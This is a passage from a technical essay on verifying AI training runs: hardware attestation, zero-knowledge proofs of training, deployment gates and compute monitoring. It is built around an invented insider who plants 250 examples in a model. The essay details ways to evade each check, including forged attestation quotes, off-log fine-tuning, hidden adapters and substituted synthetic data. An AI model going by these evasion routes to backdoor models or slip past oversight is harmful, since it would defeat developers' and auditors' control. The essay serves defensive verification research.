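| Task | Where the data are | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Added time, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | Memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2 | Disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | Disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B | Disk | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
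| Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B | No dataset | 12.9 min | 13.5 min | 4.8% |
| Preprocessing text | Disk | 3.9 min | 6.3 min | 38% |

Keeping the data on disk while training GPT-2 cut the data's memory use from 2.74 gigabytes to 0.04. The multiset hash takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds per example whatever the task, so its relative overhead is highest for jobs that do little else with each example, such as preprocessing. However, a company needs to attest preprocessing only once for each dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations, although their measurements reach 11.4% for a chat session.

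They also modeled the procedure in Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break a security protocol. It confirmed that an attacker who controls the hypervisor, disk and network can't get a false quote accepted, provided the chips and Intel's software work as intended.

### The cost on newer chips

Every run in the table used a confidential virtual machine, so the times without PAL\*M already include the overhead of confidential mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, measured that overhead on a newer machine. They trained models on a single server with eight B200 GPUs, both with and without confidential mode.

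A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13%. A model of about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token took 11% longer with protection. All the extra time went into encrypting what the GPUs sent one another, so the percentage increase is larger when the calculations are faster. With 8-bit arithmetic, it was 24% for the 41-billion-weight model.

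These tests were much smaller than training on a frontier cluster, where thousands of GPUs in many servers exchange results at every step. PAL\*M used one GPU. The only model it trained from scratch had 124 million weights, and its fine-tuning runs changed a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Asad and Grunseid used one server and didn't measure attestation.

Traffic between servers may be the hardest part. Confidential mode blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network, so data must pass through the CPUs of both servers. The encrypted path from a GPU to its CPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding CPU threads doesn't speed it up. A new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines could restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers in this test didn't support it.

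When a training run is distributed, multiset hashes from separate servers are easy to combine, but it is unclear how a verifier should handle one corrupted server among many. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this security question to future work. So far, the evidence supports attesting fine-tuning on a single server much more strongly than attesting pre-training.

Companies with older GPUs can instead have a protected program on the processor recompute a random sample of the GPUs' results. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a way to prove that a company added the promised privacy noise during training. Running everything in the protected environment made language-model training 8 to 9.2 times slower. Leaving the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs and checking a sample added only 4.4% to 14.9% to training time.

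This would let the previous section's spot checks run in a safer place, but they would still be weak against rare changes. Ge and colleagues accept that a few false steps may escape detection because, in their experiments, falsifying the GPUs' results in only a few steps improved a company's model little or not at all. But Moreau has a different aim, and all 250 examples fit in one or two false steps.

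### Trusting the chip maker and the program

The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to keep their keys safe and to write sound code. In August, for example, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for vulnerabilities in the TDX module that it rated high-severity. A quote identifies the module's version, so a verifier can reject machines that lack the update.

That check depends on the chip's keys remaining secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an older generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret can sign a report in which a machine appears fully updated. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines. A malicious hypervisor redirects the security processor's memory traffic while the machine is setting up its protections,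 which leaves some of them off. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

The verifier also has to trust the program behind the launch measurement. A matching measurement shows that the approved image started, but that image may be harmful, and Moreau may have written part of it. For instance, the program might load any extra file that the settings name. If the quote doesn't cover that file, Moreau can add data without changing the image. Someone independent needs to review the source code, build the image from it and confirm that the measurement matches.

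This review takes time, and engineers change training code often. Every change to the image produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. A company could reduce this work by using one stable image for many runs and supplying the settings as separate, hashed inputs, as PAL\*M does.

### People who can touch the machine

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. That is a serious gap for an AI developer that runs its own data center, because the people who install and repair the servers are insiders too.

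Researchers published several attacks on secure enclaves in 2025 and 2026. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes one of them, TEE.fail, in which the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and takes over the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then run AI programs without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers told SecurityWeek that this worked because NVIDIA's attestation relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

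An administrator of a training cluster may already control the operating system and would need only a few minutes of physical access to a server. With an extracted key, Moreau could write a quote that names the approved program, dataset 7c90 and any weights, without running anything in a protected environment.

A year later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that an attacker can also forge a launch measurement without extracting a key. Their device, whose parts cost $159, drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if they were current. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because old data still decrypt correctly. On an Intel machine, the researchers gave a virtual machine of their own the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the TDX module then issued a valid report for it. They say the possible attackers include rogue technicians,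 system administrators and contractors with access to the racks.

The chip makers do not promise to prevent this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. AMD did issue fixes for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that one out of scope too.

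In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's Valamehr (2026) nevertheless lists protection against "malicious insiders" as one of TDX's goals. The two positions are compatible only if the insider attacks through software and never opens the server.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and an earlier attack largely to the way current processors encrypt memory, which always produces the same encrypted result for the same data at the same address. Fully fixing this requires new chips with different encryption hardware. Until then, guards, cameras and locked racks have to provide part of the protection. They protect more if someone other than the suspect controls them. A developer that rents its servers from a cloud company already has some of this separation, since its engineers normally can't enter the building.

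Guarding the company's own servers doesn't help if the verifier accepts quotes from any genuine chip. Moreau could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use that key to sign for the training run. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related problem with connections to protected servers. A client can check a legitimate server's attestation and still send its data to a compromised machine, because the check covers the server's software but not its location. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

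A verifier can reduce this vulnerability by keeping a list of the individual machines it accepts. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organization running the machines endorse them. This works well for a customer who trusts the organization and fears outsiders. An auditor who suspects the organization's executives would want someone else to inspect the machines and keep the list.

### What the quote would prove about the invented run

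Suppose the training service runs job 90112 in a confidential virtual machine, hashes the dataset in protected memory and puts the quote in the log. If the quote passes every check and nobody has broken the hardware, the auditor can conclude that the approved program started from weights a41f, trained on dataset 7c90 with the logged settings, and produced weights 1e5b. This conclusion covers all 10,000 steps, so packing the 250 examples into one step doesn't help Moreau here, as it does against random replays.

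The conclusion is strong but narrow, as the following cases show.

| What Moreau does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Replaces the dataset after its approval | The dataset hash in the quote is not 7c90 |
| Adds a line to the training program | The launch measurement doesn't match the approved image |
| Replaces the new weights after the run | The file's hash differs from the one in the quote |
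| Puts the 250 examples into the dataset before its approval | Nothing wrong: the quote correctly names 7c90 |
| Runs the job with ten seeds and submits the run with the weakest refusals | Nothing wrong, unless the company logs every start or fixes the seed in advance |
| Trains the new weights further on a spare machine and releases the result | No valid quote for the released file, but only if somebody asks for one or the servers refuse weights without one |
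| Signs a false quote with a key taken from a server | Nothing wrong in the quote itself |

An auditor could still catch the false quote by repeating the run exactly, because training a41f on dataset 7c90 will not produce the weights that Moreau made with the extra examples. But repeating the run requires access to the data and the weights, which the quote was supposed to make unnecessary.

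## Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a file, or an exchange of messages, that convinces a verifier that a calculation came out as claimed and reveals nothing else about it. It would let the auditor check the arithmetic of job 90112 without seeing the data or the weights and without trusting a chip maker. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes the company far more computation than the training itself. Trusted hardware still gives a similar assurance with less computation.

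### What the company would prove

For the invented run, the company would prove, roughly, that it knows a dataset with hash 7c90 and starting weights with hash a41f, and that the approved program turns them into weights with hash 1e5b. The auditor would see only the hashes, the program's settings and the proof.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a claim into steps. For each step, there must be a batch of examples from the committed dataset, a gradient calculated from that batch, and running averages for the optimizer, such that the update rule gives the next weights. Each step must also start from the weights the previous step produced.

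An honest company can prove a true claim without revealing anything else to the verifier, and a company that cheats has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. The claim about 7c90 is false because the run included 250 extra examples, and controlling the servers doesn't help Moreau prove it. The proof also doesn't depend on a signing key that Moreau could steal.

### Turning a training step into equations

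Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, describe the first system that proves every part of a fine-tuning step for a large language model. (They later renamed it VeriLoRA.) Like most proof systems, it works with whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, here one of about 77 digits. The weights therefore have to become whole numbers first. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.50 becomes 50, a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 10, and a gradient of 0.2 becomes 20. The update rule turns into an equation, which cryptographers call a constraint:

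100 × new weight = 100 × old weight − learning rate × gradient

4,800 = 5,000 − 200

If the company claimed a new weight of 0.46, the left side would be 4,600 and the equation would fail. A complete step needs constraints for the forward pass (which calculates the model's output and its error), the backward pass (which calculates the gradients) and the update.

Checking every equation separately would take the auditor at least as long as the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of the resources these proofs require, describes three tools that avoid this. One is a commitment that the company can open at a single point to prove that one value is correct while keeping the rest hidden.

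Another is the sumcheck protocol, which handles long sums. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's work, consists almost entirely of them. Suppose the company has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. A formula places them at the corners of a square:

f(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 2x(1 − y) + 7xy

When x and y are 0 or 1, f gives back the four numbers. The check then runs as follows:

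1. The company adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 and confirms that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 10, for which 8 + x is 18.
3. The company sends f(10, y), which simplifies to 32y − 7. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 and confirms that −7 + 25 = 18.
4. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, for which 32y − 7 is 121. The company opens its commitment to show that f(10, 4) really is 121.

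A company that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in step 1. That line meets the true one at one point at most, and the auditor picks x from about 10^76 numbers, so the false line will almost certainly give a wrong value at x. The error then carries through to the last step, where the commitment exposes it. Checking the total of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking the total of about a million (2^20) takes 20.

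The third tool, the lookup, handles functions that don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities. The company proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues' tables have 65,536 rows, and their program splits larger inputs into pieces that fit.

The auditor doesn't have to be present. The company can derive the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

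### Why proving takes longer than training

AI chips have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication takes many smaller ones, and until very recently these systems did not use those circuits.

The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, most of which ordinary training discards within moments. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model at two bytes per weight. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

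The company must then commit to all these values and open the commitments where the protocol requires it. When Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the unchanging weights took about 11.5 seconds per step, regardless of text length. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens of text and 54.6 seconds for 2,048.

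Chips that speed up one part of the proving work help less than their designers' figures suggest, because the bottleneck moves to another part. One design in the review made sumcheck eight times faster but sped up the whole proof by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. Of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues compared, three were tested on neural networks, all of which were image models.

### Ten thousand steps

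VeriLoRA keeps its costs down by covering only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W, LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training changes only the 65,536 weights in B and A.

On one A100 GPU, Liao and colleagues needed 122 seconds to prove a single step for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Xia and colleagues put this at about a thousand times the duration of the step itself. The verifier needed less than four seconds. Each of these steps used one example, while each step of the invented run uses 128. The table shows the figures applied to that run, with the last two rows based on the assumption that the time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

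| Model and batch | Proving one step | Proving 10,000 steps on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 1 example | 122 seconds | 14 days |
| 13 billion weights, 1 example | 249 seconds | 29 days |
| 3 billion weights, 128 examples | 4.3 hours | 5 years |
| 13 billion weights, 128 examples | 8.9 hours | 10 years |

A company could split the work among many GPUs, because once the run is over it knows the weights at the start of every step. A thousand GPUs would finish the work in even the last row of the table in under four days. The table leaves out the time for commitments, which adds 156 to 554 seconds per one-example step. The company can reuse the commitments to the frozen weights, but it has to make new ones for the intermediate values at every step.

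The factor of a thousand may also be too low. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped design VeriLoRA, ran it again on a 7-billion-weight model. Proving took 5,000 times as long as an ordinary training step on the same machine for short texts, and 11,000 times as long for texts of 2,048 tokens.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) has a faster reported time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps. The review lists its model size as not reported, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a better method. Its more useful contribution is tying the arithmetic to an approved dataset. Before training, the company puts a hash of every example, with its source and license, into a Merkle tree. Each step's proof then shows that the batch came from that tree. The company can either derive the order from a public seed, so that the auditor knows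 which entries each batch used, or keep the choice secret and prove only that every entry belongs to the tree. The system combines all the step proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

Both systems prove a calculation with rounded whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, which round differently. Akgül and colleagues therefore accept each new weight if it lies within a set tolerance. They acknowledge that tightening the tolerance strengthens the guarantee but makes the proof larger. Tolerances also allowed forged proofs to pass in early versions of proof-of-learning, although a forger here would have to stay within the limit for every weight at every step.

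### Proving something about the finished weights

A company can avoid the cost of all those steps by proving a different kind of claim. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave out the training and prove only how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The company commits to the weights.
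3. The auditor picks the test texts. The company can no longer adjust the weights to suit them.
4. The company runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

Proving takes the same amount of time regardless of how many steps the model trained for. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these figures by adding separate timings of a model's parts, run on artificial inputs, rather than by timing a complete proof. For comparison, they cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with only 10 million weights.

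In the invented entry, such a proof would strengthen the line about tests by showing that the scores belong to the weights the company committed to, not to a cleaner model submitted for testing. Someone would still have to link those weights to the served copy, because the proof uses a version of them rounded to whole numbers, and rounding can change a model's behavior.

It is much weaker evidence against a hidden change, because the auditor has to choose a text that reveals the change. A model with a backdoor can score normally on every text that lacks the trigger, and a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^20 possibilities. A proof of every update would expose the 250 examples because they are not in dataset 7c90, without anyone having to guess what they teach. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

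The method works better when the auditor already has a specific suspicion. A customer who believes that the company trained on their emails could supply one as the test text. An unusually low error on that email would suggest that the model had memorized it.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a company could prove that every update is correct and still choose to prove only the run it likes best, because it usually picks the random seed. They propose proving instead that the finished model lies close to the best possible model for the committed data. This leaves the company little room to choose, and the size of the claim to be proved doesn't depend on the number of steps. But it works only for convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl over all possible weights, with a lowest point to measure from.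 It doesn't help with language models, whose error has many separate low points.

### A design for pre-training

No existing system comes close to proving a pre-training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. They argue that this comes from the way people build the proofs and propose a design in which the company commits to everything but proves only small random samples:

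1. Before training, the company publishes one hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the run, including the model's layers, the numerical precision and the seeds.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The company trains for one step on them and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During the real run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the company publishes the resulting Merkle roots in a chain.
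4. A device on the cables between the servers hashes the traffic that passes through.
5. After the auditor has signed the end of a stretch of the chain, the auditor picks a step, a set of values and random entries within it. The company repeats that step and proves that the entries match the published roots and the recorded traffic, and that the arithmetic is correct.

Without the network device, every commitment would come from the company, which could publish a consistent set for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a passive device that the auditor owns. A network card that attests its own software would be easier to install but would protect less well against a capable attacker.

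The proofs in this design would cover the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs actually performed. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and express the rounding as equations in whole numbers, using about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. This requires exactly repeatable training, which accounts for most of the design's overhead.

To check a large matrix multiplication, the proof tests 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

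0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

If only one entry in a million is wrong, the test detects the error about 0.5% of the time. Extra training examples normally change a large share of the gradients, so the test should catch them in any step where it checks the gradients. It could miss a careful edit to a handful of weights.

Most steps would never be tested this way. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would therefore cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the $100 million they assume the training costs. They suggest 10,000 challenges that each check a single operation and 610 larger ones, ten of which cover a full step, for about $326,000 in total. Even if every challenge fell on a different step, a single false step would have an 11% chance of being challenged,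 and that challenge might check an operation that was correct.

An auditor can look for undeclared data with less work by opening random training inputs and checking that they belong to the dataset. If a company secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven openings would reveal this with 99% probability. Finding at least one of Moreau's 250 examples among 1.28 million with the same probability would take about 23,600 openings. Moreau could also commit to approved examples and train on others. Every opened input would then pass the check, and the auditor could expose the substitution only by challenging the arithmetic of a step that used the other examples.

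Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2% to 10% overhead to training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026. Both figures are projections. The researchers measured the overhead of repeatable training but calculated most of the rest from assumed speeds. A related system in Xia and colleagues' review gives some reason for caution, because it added 11% to 36% overhead to training. It commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later repeats samples in trusted hardware. For a 14-billion-weight model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, which would be 112 to 190 terabytes for the invented run.

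The timetable also depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done even for a language model with a million weights. If there is a fundamental obstacle to doing so, the design will need rethinking.

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The model computes each token's route as it runs, so the specification can't fix the route in advance. This excludes Instella-MoE and many of the largest open models. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recording the seed used for each generated answer so that a verifier could reproduce it, and starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics and code.

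The network device also cannot monitor the data that GPUs exchange inside one server. A fine-tuning run that fits on a single eight-GPU machine would send no training traffic past it.

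## Finding training that never entered the log

Moreau could bypass the log with a run on a single machine. Suppose job 90112 runs exactly as approved and produces the weights 1e5b. That night, Moreau copies the weights to a spare server, trains them a little longer on the 250 extra examples with logging off, and deploys the result as assistant-6.1. The witnesses have signed the right roots, a replay of the approved run matches, and the hardware quote is genuine, but all this evidence is about 1e5b, which users no longer reach.

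*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared uses.

The company can notice an unlogged training run when somebody uses its chips to train the model or when somebody loads the new weights onto a server. Loading is easier to control because the company knows which servers handle user requests and what each one should be running.

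### A gate in front of the servers

Browsers refuse certificates that lack evidence of logging, and a company could make its servers refuse model weights that lack it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a similar check for ordinary software. It applies to every service that runs on Borg, Google's internal system for running programs in data centers. The check ensures that somebody has reviewed and approved a program before it goes into production, and its stated purpose is to reduce insider risk. In the version that Google offers cloud customers, each stage of the release process, such as the build or the security scan, signs the program. The system checks the signatures at deployment and blocks any program that fails.

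Weights need a longer check, because most models start from an earlier one and can inherit its faults. A server about to load the 8-bit copy of assistant-6.1 would do the following:

1. Hash the file while copying it into memory. The result should be d26c.
2. Ask the log for a proof that d26c is in it, under a root that enough witnesses have countersigned.
3. Read in the entry that d26c is a compressed copy of 1e5b, and check the release service's signature.
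4. Look up the run that produced 1e5b. Check that Adeyemi and Lindqvist signed before it began, and that its dataset, code and settings match what they approved.
5. Repeat this for the parent weights, a41f, and for their parents, back to random starting weights or to a model that the company accepted when it set up the log. A model made by averaging three checkpoints has three parents, and all three must pass.
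6. Load the weights only if every link passes, and log the attempt either way.

The hash of Moreau's file isn't in the log, so the server stops at step 2. To get past that step, Moreau would have to persuade two people to approve the file or forge their approval.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that was submitted to the IETF and expired in October, extends the chain to individual answers. The server signs each answer together with the hash of its weights. An auditor can then trace the answer back through signed records of the deployment and the weights to a signed Merkle root of the training data. But the record of the weights has no field for parent weights, so for a fine-tuned model, the chain could miss everything before the last training run.

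### Weights that change after loading

Moreau could also let the server load the approved weights and replace them an hour later. A program can catch this by periodically rehashing the weights in running servers' memory. The checks must come at unpredictable times, or Moreau could put the approved weights back just before each one.

Suppose the program checks each server at random, once a day on average. If the altered weights run on one server for six hours, the chance of catching them is

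1 − e^(−0.25) = 22%

If they run on ten servers for the same six hours, it rises to 92%. An attacker who wants to influence a single conversation may need only a few minutes on one server.

If Moreau controls the server, it could keep a copy of the approved weights for the check and answer users with different weights. The company can detect this by having a separate machine recompute a random sample of the answers from the approved weights. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what that machine needs to know to get exactly the same result: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is answering users, and logging it takes one whole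 number per step.

Customers can't do this because they don't have the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes giving them a zero-knowledge proof of which model answered a request. The service would make the proofs in the background so that users don't have to wait. A customer would see the model's identifier and a record of its updates, but not its weights or hidden prompt. The goal is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most about one in a million responses, so even a few missing proofs would be suspicious.

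### What gets past the gate

The gate as described checks only the main weights. Low-rank adaptation does not change them. It produces a small extra file, called an adapter, which a server can load alongside them. For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter in the earlier example is 131 kilobytes. If Moreau trains an adapter on the 250 examples, the main weights still hash to d26c. The gate must therefore require a separate entry for every adapter and an approval for each combination of adapter and model.

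System prompts need the same treatment, since someone can instruct a model to favor a supplier by adding one sentence. The entry for the invented run includes the prompt's hash, 88e1, so the gate can check the prompt against it. Other software may add text to a request before it reaches the model, so the gate has to cover that software too.

Models also do a lot of work before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access to it. A gate that protects only the public service would not cover such a model, even if the model was writing its successor's training code. But researchers constantly try new checkpoints, and requiring two approvals for each would slow them down badly. As a compromise, internal servers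 could require a log entry, but not approval, for any weights they load. Moreau's run would then need at least a log entry before its weights could be loaded on those servers.

Moreau could also use the unlogged model without serving it to anyone. Dataset invoices-3 contains 180,000 examples that assistant-5 supposedly wrote. Moreau could secretly train a copy of assistant-5 and have that copy write them instead. The panda experiment showed that such text can pass on a trait even if a reader finds nothing wrong with it. The approvers would see ordinary invoices, and the dataset would pass the gate because every recorded parent was approved. An auditor could expose the substitution by regenerating some of the examples with the real assistant-5 from the same prompts and seeds, provided the company had logged those and could repeat the calculation exactly.

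Finally, the gate's administrator could add Moreau's file to the approved weights or remove the gate's software from a server. Changes to the gate's rules should therefore require two approvers and their own log entry. The company can also have its servers attest that they are running the gate before the router sends them any users. An attacker would then also need to control the router or a chip's signing key.

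### Locking the weights themselves

A company could also stop Moreau earlier by making the copied file unreadable. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets agreed conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

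1. A program in a protected environment asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU where required, sign a report that ties the challenge to a measurement of the program and to a key for receiving the answer.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the report is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open.

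OPAQUE designed this exchange to protect a developer's weights from customers who run them on their own machines. Inside a company, it could also protect weights from Moreau. A copy of 1e5b on a spare server is useless if the weights exist only in encrypted form, the broker gives the key only to the approved training and serving programs, and those programs cannot save an unencrypted copy.

The public demonstration provides little evidence about real hardware. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the GPU's cryptography. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even on real chips, the broker can't distinguish an authorized signing key from one an attacker has extracted, as researchers did with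 TEE.fail.

### How little computing a fine-tuning run takes

If Moreau does get readable weights, the company could still notice the training. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, inspectors estimate a data center's total computation from measurements such as its power use and check that the declared jobs add up to that total.

This works for big runs, but a fine-tuning run is tiny beside a large cluster's daily total. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* provides convenient figures. One rack of 72 GPUs performs about 2.88 × 10^17 calculations per second in practice, and a cluster for training a frontier model might have 440 racks. In a day, such a cluster performs

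440 × 2.88 × 10^17 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 calculations

Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token. Lucid Computing assumes that a current frontier model uses about 400 billion weights for each token. If the 1.28 million examples in the invented run average 1,000 tokens, repeating the whole run with the extra examples takes

6 × 400 billion × 1.28 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 calculations

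That is about three hours of work for one rack, or 0.028% of the cluster's daily total. A model this large would probably need several racks to hold it during training, but the total work stays the same. Instead of repeating the run, Moreau could go through only the 250 examples ten times, which would take the equivalent of 21 seconds on one rack, or less than a millionth of the cluster's daily total.

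No estimate of total use is accurate enough to reveal either. Lucid Computing notes that the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B used between 38% and 43% of the chips' theoretical capacity. An inspector who assumes 40% when the true figure is 41% misjudges total use by about 2.5%, which is roughly ninety times the size of the three-hour run. Cankaya doesn't expect totals to be enough even between states, because they reveal little about what the chips were doing.

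### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips themselves record what they were training, so that governments could check whether large training runs followed agreed rules:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
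2. The software hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. For each hash, the owner supplies a transcript of the training run that produced those weights. The inspectors check it with methods like proof-of-learning.
4. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips for tampering and make sure that the owner has reported their snapshots.

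A big run uses many chips for a long time, and inspectors need to find only one of those chips to detect it. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's with 90% probability, they would need about 24,300 inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 chips. The invented run takes about a hundredth of GPT-3's computation, and for the same owner Shavit's formula gives about 204,000 inspections every 30 days, or about two per chip. Shavit says the system doesn't apply to small-scale training or to fine-tuning existing models.

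A company investigating its own staff could skip the visits and have every chip send its hashes to a central server. At Shavit's rate, the three-hour run would then have a 59% chance of leaving at least one snapshot that matches nothing in the log, and the 21-second version would have a 0.2% chance. Hourly snapshots would raise the 21-second version's chance to 34%, but there would be about nine pauses a second across the cluster's 31,680 chips. If the chips were all training one model together, each pause could delay the others.

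### Hashing the traffic

Newer designs watch the cables instead of the chips, because companies could add the equipment to data centers they already have. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data center. (The network device in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* is similar but sits between servers.) Cankaya's working paper builds a larger system around such devices:

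1. The devices hash the traffic without interpreting it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random.
3. The owner feeds the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside the data center. Some of these belong to the owner, some to the inspectors and some to a third party.
4. The computers repeat the work and compare their results. They release a verdict only if they agree.

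If 10,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.030% of the records are false. The three-hour run happens to make up about the same share of a single day's computation. If the inspectors made 10,000 checks every day, each equally likely to fall on any part of that day's computation, they would have a 94% chance of hitting that run and about a 0.5% chance of hitting the 21-second version.

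Even these odds hold only if the hidden training appears in the records. The devices could surround units as small as a few hundred chips, but training inside one unit would send no data past them until somebody moved a file in or out. The 250 examples would go in, and an adapter of perhaps a few megabytes would come out. A check that happened to pick the adapter would expose the training, because the owner couldn't explain the file as a model's answer to a prompt.

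Parts of this system don't exist yet, including a device Cankaya wants that would remove hidden signals from the traffic and have its logic built into the circuits so that nobody could reprogram it.

Proofs of compartmentalization, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, are meant to reveal training without making developers disclose confidential information. A chatbot's answer depends on fixed weights and one conversation, so a data center can divide this work into many small, separate pieces. In training, however, each step depends on the weights that all earlier steps have changed. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a data center can't pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, though this claim doesn't extend to a run of 21 seconds.

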